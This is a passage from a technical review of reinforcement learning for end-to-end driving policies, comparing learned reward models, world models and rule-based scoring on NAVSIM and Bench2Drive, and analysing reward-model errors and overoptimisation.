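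EPDMS on NAVSIM version 2 rose from 85.1 for Epona to 87.7. The no-collision score rose from 97.1 to 98.0 and the drivable-area score from 95.7 to 97.2, while ego progress fell from 88.6 to 87.8. Yang and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some progress for safety. Extended comfort, which the reward leaves out, rose from 67.8 to 72.4, whereas in IRL-VLA it fell. The smooth vocabulary is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

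The ablations, in which one part is replaced or removed at a time, complicate the picture:

| Version | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| Epona before reinforcement learning | 85.1 |
| One-step prediction without the special training for it | 86.4 |
| Without the dense reward model | 87.0 |
| Reward model trained on 20% of its data | 87.5 |
| Full method | 87.7 |
| Sampling as in WorldRFT | 86.6 |
| Sampling as in Flow-GRPO | 87.0 |

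Without the special training, Epona's one-step predictions become blurred and errors build up from frame to frame. A policy trained on those predictions still got half the full gain. The reward head also receives the trajectory and the current scene, so it can probably score many plans without an accurate prediction.

Using a fifth of the reward data lowers the score by only 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalises well from little data. The small drop could also mean that the reward model's accuracy is not the main limit on the policy. A plot of the learned score against the rule score during training would help distinguish these two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

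The last two rows show results for methods that explore without the vocabulary. WorldRFT, an earlier method, adds random noise to individual points of the trajectory, and Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the process that generates it. Yang and colleagues argue that the jagged trajectories both methods produce make the world model hallucinate more, which makes the reward less accurate. The scores are consistent with this, but they did not measure hallucinations separately, and a policy could also do worse because it was trained on trajectories unsuitable for driving.

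Preparing the models takes much longer than the reinforcement learning that uses them. On 32 GPUs, adapting Epona took about a day, the one-step training three days and the reward model about a week, while the reinforcement learning took eight hours.

### Safe predictions for unsafe plans

World models for driving are especially prone to predicting a safe outcome for an unsafe trajectory. This happens because the driving logs they are trained on contain many close calls but almost no crashes, since human drivers resolve nearly all dangerous situations in time.

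A network can also learn to treat our car keeping its speed as a sign that the road ahead will be clear, because drivers mostly keep their speed behind another car when that car is moving away and brake when it isn't. This correlation holds in the logs, but it fails when a policy proposes to keep its speed behind a car that is stopping, because the proposal doesn't change what the other car does. This is the same causal confusion that occurs in imitation learning, but here it affects the model that supplies the reward.

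*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests for this with dashcam recordings of 100 real crashes. Each world model gets one image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, then predicts the video that follows. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista and GEM, two widely used driving world models, predicted the collision in 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes, respectively. With so little time left, ordinary uncertainty about the future can't explain the misses.

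People inspected the videos to see how the crash had disappeared. Most often the car left the path given to the model, for example by stopping. In another common type of failure, either the other vehicle moved at the same speed as the car, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These two types account for nearly two thirds of the scenes. In some of the remaining scenes, the other vehicle swerved or faded from view.

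The same paper trains a corrected model on both ordinary driving and accident videos, using a loss that gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. This model predicted the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also predicted collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. This is a small increase in false alarms, and the rate is too low for the model to be predicting a crash whenever the footage looks like a dashcam video. Vista and GEM had not trained on this collection, so some of the gap between them and the corrected model may come from unfamiliar footage.

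The difference between the two models' predictions also affects decisions. On 200 NAVSIM scenes where exactly one of two policies had a successful plan, choosing by Vista's predictions gave an average PDMS of 63.7, and choosing by the corrected model's gave 78.3. Always choosing the successful plan would have given 95.9. In six trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart, the corrected model selected braking at all 30 moments when the dummy was crossing, while Vista selected it at 9. Both models used the same reward function, so the differences come from the predictions.

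Drawing more samples from an uncorrected model is unlikely to solve the problem. *StressDream* (2026) searches for the random noise that makes a video model produce a particular event. Even with this search, a driving model not trained on collisions produced less convincing collisions than a collision-trained model did with random sampling. Penalizing uncertain predictions can also fail, because a model can wrongly predict a safe ending with high confidence.

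### AD-R1 and made-up failures

In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) show how this error, which they call optimistic bias, affects reinforcement learning. Their world model predicts the next three seconds as a 3D grid of cubes, each 40 centimetres on a side and labelled as road, vehicle, building and so on. Hand-written rules then calculate the reward from the predicted grid. A collision, for example, is an overlap between the cubes of the policy's car and those of another road user.

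To teach the model about failures, Yan and colleagues edit safe recordings from nuScenes. They pick a target, such as another car's future position, a wall, or a point just off the road, and bend the car's path towards it:

$$p_k = (1-\gamma_k)\,p_k^{\text{inertial}} + \gamma_k\,p_k^{\text{intercept}}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2$$

The inertial position is where the car would be if it kept moving as before, and the intercept position is where it would be if it headed straight for the target. With six half-second steps, $\gamma$ takes the values 0.03, 0.11, 0.25, 0.44, 0.69 and 1, so the car gradually leaves its original course and reaches the target at the last step.

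The training target for the new path is the recorded grids, shifted and rotated to fit the car's new position. This takes little computation, but the other road users keep their recorded motion even when the car drives into them. The model can therefore learn that the two vehicles overlap, which is enough to calculate a penalty, but it doesn't learn how other road users would react.

The supplement to the conference version, *AD-R1* (2026), reports 1,800 synthetic clips, of which 40% are collisions with moving road users, 30% collisions with fixed objects and 30% departures from the road. The synthetic clips make up 20% of the training samples. Two changes to the network also help it follow the given path. One emphasises the features along that path, and the other penalises any distance between the predicted car and its commanded position. The penalty addresses the most common failure in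 the dashcam test, in which the predicted car left its path.

The test set has 450 further clips with unsafe trajectories. It measures the overlap between predicted and correct grids, where 100 is a perfect match:

| World model | Whole scene | Around the car's path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| I²-World | 30.9 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| AD-R1 | 40.2 | 45.9 | 25.1 |

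AD-R1 builds on I²-World, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. AD-R1 more than doubles the overlap around the car's path, but the test failures seem to be the same synthetic kind it was trained on, which gives it an advantage. Even the corrected model places other road users rather poorly.

The most important result comes from training the same policy, DiffusionDrive, against different versions of the model:

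| World model used for reinforcement learning | PDMS of the policy |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 88.1 |
| I²-World, without failure data | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures | 89.1 |
| With synthetic failures and the network changes | 89.3 |
| With the full set of reward rules as well | 89.8 |

Reinforcement learning against the uncorrected model lowered the imitation-trained policy's PDMS by 2.8 points. Adding synthetic failures changed this to a gain of 1.0. This is good evidence that over-optimistic predictions can damage a policy, but Yan and colleagues do not report whether the learned score rose while the PDMS fell, which would be needed to show over-optimisation.

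Training the model on more failures can make the policy worse. When half of the training samples were synthetic, the model got slightly better at predicting the area around the car's path, but the policy's PDMS dropped to 87.4, again below the starting point. The supplement attributes this to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips, which made predictions of the whole scene less accurate.

Safety also improved less than the paper's language suggests. The full method lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.8% to 1.6%. Most of the gain in PDMS came from staying on the road and making more progress. A second policy, ReCogDrive, scored 91.9 with the method, compared with 86.5 after imitation and 90.8 after its own reinforcement learning, which used NAVSIM as the simulator.

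DreamerAD improved its policy without any correction for optimistic bias, probably because it calculates the reward differently from AD-R1. DreamerAD's reward head trains on predicted futures paired with the scoring program's true grades. If the world model makes an obstacle vanish and the label is still 0, the head can learn to rely on the current scene and the trajectory instead. AD-R1 uses untrained rules, which can't penalise a collision with an obstacle that is missing from the predicted grid.

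### Hazardous driving from a simulator

*ReSim* uses hazardous driving from the CARLA simulator to train both its video world model and the reward module described earlier. The world model's training mixture has about 4 million clips of web driving video, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. A competent planner drives in part of the CARLA data, and the car's steering and speed are random in the rest. The real videos teach the model what streets look like, and the simulated ones show it what happens when a car leaves the road or hits something.

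The test used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. On their own, the policies scored 47.7 and 47.2 PDMS. Choosing between their plans with ReSim's predicted video and reward gave 74.1, or 69.7 if the world model had trained without the simulated data. Choosing by a reward from Vista gave 59.2, which is lower than the 66.8 from averaging the two plans, so a scorer based on an unsuitable world model can be less useful than no scorer.

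The simulated data accounts for 4.4 points of the improvement, and perfect choices would have scored 94.2, so most of the wrong choices have some other cause. *ReSim* leaves training a policy inside the model to future work, partly because the model generates video too slowly.

### Bad trajectories without predicted outcomes

A policy can also learn directly from failures, without a reward. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world-action model, a single network that generates both the future video and the car's trajectory. The paper's method, NegWAM, searches a vocabulary of about 16,000 trajectories for those that average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's path but have an EPDMS of 0. About 86% of the training samples have at least one such trajectory.

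One part of the loss pushes the policy's trajectory away from these failures. If a failure lies at a distance $a$ from the human's trajectory and $d$ from the policy's, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

For a typical failure with $a = 0.8$ metres, the loss penalises the policy only when it comes within 0.72 metres of the failure. The human's trajectory is 0.8 metres away and isn't penalised, so the penalty doesn't conflict with imitation there. Another part of the loss trains the network to rank the human's trajectory above the failures in the same scene.

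On navhard, the two-stage test, EPDMS rose from 37.7 to 40.4. The same amount of extra training without the failures gave 38.2, so including them accounts for about 2.2 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because Zhang and colleagues compared settings on navhard itself, and the other settings they tried scored between 39.0 and 39.8.

The sub-scores show that the policy mostly learned to stay on the road. In the first stage, drivable-area compliance rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while the no-collision score fell from 96.8 to 96.6. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with rendered images, the overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. All of the gain came from the easy scenes, and the score on the extreme scenes fell from 12.6 to 10.8.

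NegWAM avoids the problem of optimistic predictions without correcting them. The network learns from failures which trajectories to avoid, but it is never trained on video of what would happen on them. Its predictions could therefore be as over-optimistic as before if they were used to reward new trajectories.

### Artefacts that reveal the answer

A policy can also exploit errors in the images it trains on. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system. The company trains its policy in simulation, but by imitation and without a reward. When the simulated car strays from the human's path, a separate model with access to later frames of the recording supplies the correct way back.

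In one of comma.ai's two simulators, a program takes a recorded image, estimates the distance to everything in it, and redraws it from the car's new position. The redrawn image has visible flaws, which grow as the new position gets farther from the recorded one. The policy learned to use these flaws to predict the right action. This works in the simulator, but images from a real camera have no such flaws, so the policy lacks the cue when it needs to correct a real error.

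Goff and colleagues do not report the same exploit in their other simulator, which, unlike this one, is a learned world model. They did find that the learned model follows commands incompletely. Over 1,500 test runs, they commanded a half-metre move to the side, and the car in the video moved in the right direction but not as far. This may be partly because the model also receives frames from the end of the recording, and its video has to end there. If a policy training in this model drifted half a metre off course, it would receive images showing a smaller drift, and so get less practice at correcting the larger one.

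## How the policy is trained against the reward model, and what it gains

During reinforcement learning, IRL-VLA keeps the reward model fixed and updates only the policy. For each recorded scene, the policy proposes several trajectories, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### How a diffusion policy learns from a grade

IRL-VLA's diffusion policy starts from a set of rough standard trajectories with random noise added to them, and at each step the network predicts a cleaner version. During reinforcement learning the steps are partly random. The network's prediction is only the centre of a bell curve, and the next version of the trajectory is a random draw from that curve:

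$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the trajectory with $t$ steps remaining, $c$ is the policy's information about the scene, $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\sigma_t$ sets the spread of the random draws. Because of these draws, the policy produces a different trajectory each time it plans from the same scene. Jiang and colleagues store the finished trajectories with all their intermediate versions.

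The update needs the intermediate versions because it changes how probable each trajectory is under the policy. That probability is hard to calculate for a finished trajectory, since many sequences of draws could end there. For a single step it is easy, and for a whole sequence of $T$ steps the logarithms add up:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$$

Apart from a constant, the log-probability of one step is $-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, so making a step more probable means moving the network's prediction towards the draw. Suppose the network puts the last waypoint 30.0 metres ahead at some step, and the draw puts it at 30.4 metres. The update moves the prediction towards 30.4 if the finished trajectory gets a good grade, and away from it if the grade is bad. The extra 40 centimetres may have had nothing to do with the grade,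 but over many trajectories the shifts that usually come with good grades add up, and the irrelevant ones roughly cancel out.

### The loss

A grade is only useful in comparison with others. A learned score of 0.8 may be poor on an empty road and excellent in a crowded intersection. IRL-VLA therefore compares each trajectory with the rest of its group, meaning the trajectories that the policy proposed for the same scene:

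$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}}$$

where $R_i$ is the learned score of trajectory $i$ and $N$ the size of the group. The result, called the advantage, is positive for trajectories that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. The loss then combines the advantages with the step probabilities. As Jiang and colleagues print it, with the symbols adapted,

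$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\log\pi_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{t-1}\mid x^{(i)}_t,c\big)\,\hat A_i \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + w_{\text{IL}}\,L_{\text{IL}}$$

Minimising the first term makes the steps that produce good trajectories more probable and the steps that produce bad ones less probable. The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives less weight to the early steps, when the trajectory is still mostly noise. At the listed value of 0.99 the difference is small, since the earliest of ten steps would still have 91% of the last step's weight.

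$L_{\text{IL}}$ is the imitation loss from the first stage, and $w_{\text{IL}}$ is its weight. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of trajectories has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the policy as it was after imitation learning. For a single step where both policies have the same spread, it is simply

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

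so it grows with the squared distance between the two predictions. Developers add it as a penalty to keep the policy close to the reference, which also limits how much harm errors in the reward can do.

The KL term in the printed loss has the wrong sign. Because the divergence is subtracted, minimising the loss would push the policy away from the reference, and the divergence can grow without limit. Maximising the formula instead wouldn't fix the problem, because the first term would then make well-graded trajectories less likely. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since a policy trained to drift from the reference would be unlikely to have kept scores so close to those it started with.

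The paper's description of the algorithm is inconsistent in other ways too. Jiang and colleagues call it PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, and so does a survey of the field, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, here 20%. The pseudocode includes this limit, but the printed loss omits it. The pseudocode also has a step that moves the car to a predicted next state, although the reward model doesn't predict one. So in practice the reward model seems to score each trajectory once, without simulating what happens next.

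Standardising scores within each group makes the value network nearly redundant. The pseudocode trains this network to predict the reward in a scene, so that the update can use only the difference between the actual and predicted reward. If the network gives one value per scene, subtracting it shifts every score in the group by the same amount, and standardising removes that shift.

### One wrong score in a group of four

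Suppose the policy proposes four trajectories for one scene. Plans A, B and C are cautious, and the reward model scores them correctly. Plan D clips a parked car that the reward model fails to detect, so its learned score is 0.95 and its rule score is 0.

| Plan | Learned score | Advantage in training | Rule score | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.56 | 0.80 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.82 | −0.26 | 0.82 | +0.63 |
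| C | 0.78 | −0.87 | 0.78 | +0.52 |
| D | 0.95 | +1.69 | 0 | −1.73 |

The learned scores have a mean of 0.8375 and a standard deviation of 0.0665, so plan D's advantage is $(0.95-0.8375)/0.0665 = +1.69$. The rule scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.347, so plan D's advantage under them is $(0-0.60)/0.347 = -1.73$. The one wrong score reverses the sign of all four advantages. The update therefore makes the collision more likely and the three safe plans less likely, even though the reward model scored those three without error.

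The imitation term pulls the other way in this scene, because the human drove past the parked car without hitting it. But it pulls towards the human's path in every scene, whether or not the reward model is right, so it can't single out plan D.

Standardising can also turn tiny errors into large advantages, because the result depends only on how the scores compare with each other. In the hard scenes that Luo and colleagues describe, every plan has a rule score of 0, so the correct advantages are all zero. But a reward model would rarely give four identical predictions. If it predicts 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, the last plan gets an advantage of +1.52, nearly as much as plan D, and the differences may be pure noise.

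*AR-WAM* (November 2026), a planner that samples 32 trajectories per scene, instead divides the differences in reward by the same denominator in every scene, so nearly tied plans get small advantages. If that denominator were 0.2, the last plan in the hard scene would get +0.11 instead of +1.52, and plan D would get +0.56 instead of +1.69. A fixed denominator removes most of the effect of small reward errors but only part of the effect of a large one. AR-WAM itself has no reward model errors, because its rewards come from the official scoring program.

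Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, standardise each sub-score separately and then add the results. They argue that a single combined reward is too coarse and can lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. In the example, a collision head that missed the parked car would give all four plans the same grade, so the collision term would not affect the update. Plan D would still score highest if it made the most progress.

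### Faster driving, slightly more collisions

Jiang and colleagues tested the policy before and after reinforcement learning on the first stage of navhard, where it plans from real camera images. The scores come from the first version of their paper, published in August 2025:

| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **EPDMS** | **74.4** | **74.9** |
| Ego progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
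| No at-fault collision | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Driving direction | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Traffic lights | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| History comfort | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |

Progress changed by far the most, rising from 84% to 96% of PDM-Closed's distance. Nearly every other measure got slightly worse, including lane keeping.

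Averaged terms don't reproduce the total score exactly, but they show roughly how these changes offset each other. Ego progress has 5 of the 16 weight points in EPDMS, so a rise of 12.3 adds about 3.8 points to the weighted average. The declines in comfort, lane keeping and time to collision subtract about 0.9. The four gates multiply that average, and their combined value fell by 2.7%, which lowers the score by about another 2.5 points. That leaves a gain of about 0.4, close to the 0.5 in the table. More frequent collisions and road departures therefore cancelled most of the gain from the extra progress.

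The safety changes involve very few scenes. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports 244 real starting scenes in Navhard, while Jiang and colleagues report 136. With 244 scenes, the drop in the no-collision score amounts to three or four more crashes, and the drop in the drivable-area score to about three more plans that leave the road, so either drop could be due to chance.

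The scores in the table fit three explanations equally well. The policy may have over-optimised the reward, learning to drive faster because the reward model misses some of the resulting crashes. The reward may instead have been the printed weighted sum, which penalises a collision far less than EPDMS does. Or the policy may have made a trade that raises EPDMS itself, because a large gain in progress can outweigh a few extra crashes.

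Reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward can produce a similar trade-off between progress and collision safety. *DriveReward* reports an experiment that used the PDMS from the scoring program itself as the reward. The policy was a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. With 2 billion parameters, its progress score rose from 74.9 to 80.3 and its no-collision score fell from 97.5 to 96.9. With 8 billion parameters, its progress score rose from 79.4 to 84.7 and its no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 97.9. So the rise in progress and the fall in collision safety are not by themselves evidence of reward model errors. The drop in the drivable-area score is harder to explain this way, because both of these policies got better at staying on the road.

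Jiang and colleagues do not report the learned scores before and after training, which would help to decide between these explanations. If the collision head predicted the extra crashes, the gain in progress outweighed them in the learned reward; if it didn't, training led the policy to plans that the reward model rated too highly. The policy's rule score improved slightly, so these results don't establish over-optimisation.

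### How much imitation to keep

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with three different weights on the imitation loss:

| Imitation weight | EPDMS | Ego progress | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.9 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 72.4 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 69.8 |

Only the middle setting scored above 74.4, the policy's score before reinforcement learning. The best and worst settings differ by 1.5 points, three times the reported gain, and the value of 0.5 was chosen using the same scenes that supply the final score. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. The half-point improvement is therefore weak evidence that the method raises EPDMS at all.

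The sub-scores changed much more consistently. In all three runs, progress rose by at least 12 points, while collisions, drivable area and extended comfort got worse. The runs aren't fully independent because they share a starting policy and a reward model, but one unlucky run can't explain the decline.

According to Jiang and colleagues, training collapses when the imitation weight is as low as 0.1. The collapse was mild, since the run at that weight scored 73.4, one point below the start. It also had the most progress and the lowest scores for collisions and drivable area, as one would expect if weaker imitation left the policy freer to follow the reward model's errors. But the total score also fell at a weight of 1.0, where the policy had the least freedom. The differences are too small, and the scenes too few, to show whether that freedom caused the lower score at 0.1.

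### Newer examples and the challenge score

The supplement to the CVPR version compares the two policies scene by scene. In some real scenes, the imitation-trained policy nearly stops, while the reinforcement-trained policy keeps going. In one synthetic scene, the imitation-trained policy hits a stationary car ahead. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to similar real scenes in which the car ahead was moving, another case of causal confusion. The reinforcement-trained policy avoids this crash. In another scene, the imitation-trained policy drives in the wrong direction, and the reinforcement-trained policy runs onto the kerb.

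These examples support the claim that the policy drives more efficiently. Jiang and colleagues also call it safer, and the stationary car is a good example, but a few chosen scenes can't outweigh the lower safety scores in the August 2025 table.

The paper also credits IRL-VLA with 45.0 EPDMS and second place in the 2025 Autonomous Grand Challenge, a driving competition at CVPR. That score almost certainly belongs to an earlier system from the same team. *DiffVLA* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 45.007 EPDMS on the competition's private test set in May 2025, for a policy trained only by imitation. The IRL-VLA project page also mentions the second place and cites DiffVLA. The competition result is therefore no evidence that training on a reward model helps.

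The competition score of 45.0 combines both stages of the test, on different scenes, and the second stage is much harder. DiffVLA's no-collision score fell from 95.7 in the first stage to 81.3 in the second, and its lane-keeping score fell from 97.1 to 59.9. The 45.0 therefore doesn't mean that the policy was much worse than the 74.9 suggests.

For the DiffVLA entry, the team noticed slightly more collisions at high speed, so they slowed the planned trajectories by 2% after the network produced them. They found that this prevented collisions without much effect on the other scores. Reinforcement learning later moved IRL-VLA's policy in the opposite direction, towards more progress.

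### A direct comparison with the rule score

IRL-VLA doesn't include a policy trained on the true EPDMS, so its results can't show how much the reward model's errors reduce the policy's performance. *DriveReward*, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, makes that comparison with a quite different kind of reward model.

The reward model is trained on scenes from NAVSIM's training set, paired with human paths, planner outputs, and library paths that match the car's current motion. The scoring program grades the five PDMS terms. A simple rule grades whether each trajectory follows the navigation command, based on the sideways distance between its end point and the human's. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a large vision-language model, labels legality, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. To help Qwen label the trajectory, the pipeline draws it on the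 camera image and marks where it hits something or leaves the road. The paper gives the dataset size as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another.

The reward model is a vision-language model with 1 billion parameters. It receives the unmarked front camera image and text giving the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the trajectory. It writes a short assessment followed by the grades. Using only the front view is a limitation, because a car approaching from the side may not be in the image.

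On 5,000 samples from the NAVSIM test set, the reward model gave the right collision grade for 80.6% of trajectories and the right drivable-area grade for 81.2%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, which was not trained on this task, reached 64.2% on collisions. Accuracy on collisions fell to 71.3% when the training data left out the written assessment, so the assessment seems to matter a great deal. Accuracy on legality was 97.6%, but few trajectories in the data are illegal, so a model that always output "legal" would also score well.

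At 80.6% accuracy, about one collision grade in five is wrong. Collisions and drivable area are the two gates of PDMS, and at least one of them is graded wrongly for between 19% and 38% of the trajectories, depending on how much the errors overlap. Predictions of progress are off by 0.23 on average, which changes the PDMS by only about 0.1 when the gates are right. The accuracy figures don't measure how many of the errors give a failing plan a passing grade, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

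Even so, policies improved when they trained on these grades:

| Policy and measure | After imitation | Learned PDMS as reward | True PDMS as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter policy, PDMS on NAVSIM | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, PDMS on NAVSIM | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, Bench2Drive driving score | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Same, routes completed without an infraction | 14.5% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
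| Same, Bench2Drive comfort | 42.9 | 19.2 | 14.8 |

On NAVSIM, training with the learned reward produced a little over half the improvement that training with the true PDMS did. No-collision scores stayed level or rose by 0.1 with the learned reward, but fell with the true PDMS. Progress rose by 1.5 to 1.7 points with the learned reward, compared with more than 5 with the true PDMS. The learned reward also improved DiffusionDriveV2, a diffusion policy, from 89.1 to 90.7.

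Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with images from the CARLA simulator, whereas the reward model had been trained only on real scenes from NAVSIM. Training the policy against the reward model still raised its driving score about three quarters as much as training against the true PDMS did. This is the best evidence here that a rather inaccurate reward model can still improve a policy, although the table has only one result for each kind of reward.

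The comfort score fell by more than half with either reward, and further with the true PDMS, so errors in the reward model can't be the main cause. On NAVSIM, the comfort term was already at 100 for both policies and stayed there, so it gave them almost nothing to learn from. That term grades only single plans, whereas Bench2Drive measures acceleration, jerk and turning in the car's actual motion, including any jolt between one plan and the next. IRL-VLA's drop in extended comfort looks like a milder form of the same problem.

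### Choosing among four candidates

*DriveReward* also tests its reward model as a scorer. AdaThinkDrive, another driving policy, produced four trajectories for each scene, and the reward model picked one.

| Choice of trajectory | PDMS | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaThinkDrive's usual output | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| Reward model's choice | 90.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
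| Best of the four by true PDMS | 93.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 |

The reward model's choices raised the PDMS by 0.2 points out of a possible 2.7. They achieved most of the available progress but were worse than the usual output on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Safer candidates were available, as the last row shows, but the reward model often selected faster ones.

This is clearer evidence of exploitable errors than anything in IRL-VLA's results. The policy stays the same throughout, so the decline in safety comes entirely from picking the trajectory with the highest learned score, not from training. A trade-off built into PDMS can't explain the decline, because the perfect chooser used the same formula and got both more progress and fewer collisions. The reward model evidently scores progress more accurately than danger among plans that are all fairly good.

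The same reward model is more useful for training than for choosing among candidates, probably because training averages out some of its errors. To choose well, the model has to be right in each scene, and the four candidates from a strong policy are often close in quality. Training combines grades from many scenes, so random errors tend to cancel, and a weak but mostly correct signal can still improve the policy. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as overlooking collisions when a plan makes good progress.

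### What the rewards cost to compute

Jiang and colleagues argue for a reward world model partly because it would need less computation, but the paper and its supplement give no timings. They ran reinforcement learning for IRL-VLA on eight A100 GPUs and report no matching run with the scoring program.

Yao and colleagues found that the scoring program takes about 0.245 seconds per trajectory. A group of 32 trajectories for one scene would take nearly 8 seconds if the program scored them one after another.

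A policy can be trained without a learned reward and without running the scoring program at every step. Before training, the program scores a large set of trajectories in every scene and stores the results in a table. During training, each trajectory that the policy proposes gets the sub-scores of the most similar one in the table. A lookup takes 0.0042 seconds, or 0.13 seconds for a group of 32, and makes training about five times faster. Some scores are wrong because the most similar stored trajectory may stay just inside the kerb while the policy's goes just over it. Storing more closely spaced trajectories reduces these errors, which don't depend on whether a network has detected a parked car.

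The trajectory scorer from Li and colleagues removes even this error. Their policy can only choose from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories, and the scoring program grades all of them in each training scene. Since every option has an exact rule score, training doesn't need to sample a few and estimate from those. The update adds up the contributions of the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{A}$:

$$g = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

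where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing trajectory $a$ in scene $s$, and $\Psi$ is its standardised EPDMS. The reward also includes a penalty of 0.2 when a trajectory differs too sharply from the plan chosen just before, so it covers the extended comfort that IRL-VLA leaves out. The policy learns from these grades alone, without imitating human drivers first.

With about 103,000 training scenes, this comes to 1.7 billion gradings, which would take roughly two days on 32 machines at the speed reported for FlowR2A. The grading happens once, and training can reuse the grades in all 15 passes through the data. Training used 24 A100 GPUs.

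Training a reward model also takes a lot of compute, though it only has to be done once. *DriveReward* used 32 H20 GPUs to train its model, first on 800,000 general questions about driving and then on its own dataset. The model writes out an assessment before each set of scores, so grading must also be much slower than with IRL-VLA's small prediction heads, though *DriveReward* gives no timings either.

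On annotated scenes, a stored table of rule scores is a strong alternative to a reward model because it is fast and has smaller errors. *AR-WAM* still trains its policy on official PDMS and EPDMS rewards, with 40,000 updates for one version and 45,000 for the other. A reward model has a clearer advantage on recordings without annotations. Neither IRL-VLA nor *DriveReward* tests this advantage, since the scoring program could have graded every scene their policies trained on.

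## Why optimisation finds the errors of a learned reward

Even a fairly accurate reward model can mislead a process that looks for its highest scores. For any trajectory $\tau$, write the learned score as

$$\hat R(\tau) = R(\tau) + e(\tau)$$

where $R$ is the rule score, which counts as the true score here, and $e$ is the reward model's error. Optimisation tends to raise both terms, and the damage depends on what the errors are like and on how far the optimisation goes.

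### Choosing the highest of several scores

Suppose a policy proposes $N$ equally good trajectories for a scene, and the reward model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Across all $N$, the errors average out to about zero. But the trajectory with the highest learned score is the one with the largest error, so its score is too high on average:

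| Candidates | Expected overrating of the top one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 $s$ |
| 64 | 2.3 $s$ |
| 256 | 2.8 $s$ |
| 8,192 | 3.8 $s$ |

The overrating grows slowly, at most as fast as $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If $s$ is 0.05, the best of 64 plans is overrated by about 0.12 and the best of 8,192 by about 0.19. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is strongest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that it shrinks as the true values move further apart, in a correction to their paper of that name.

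In the example, the overrating does no harm, because any of the $N$ plans would have been equally good. If the plans do differ in quality, part of a high score reflects real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when true scores and errors are independent and normal, the expected real share of a plan's lead over the average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

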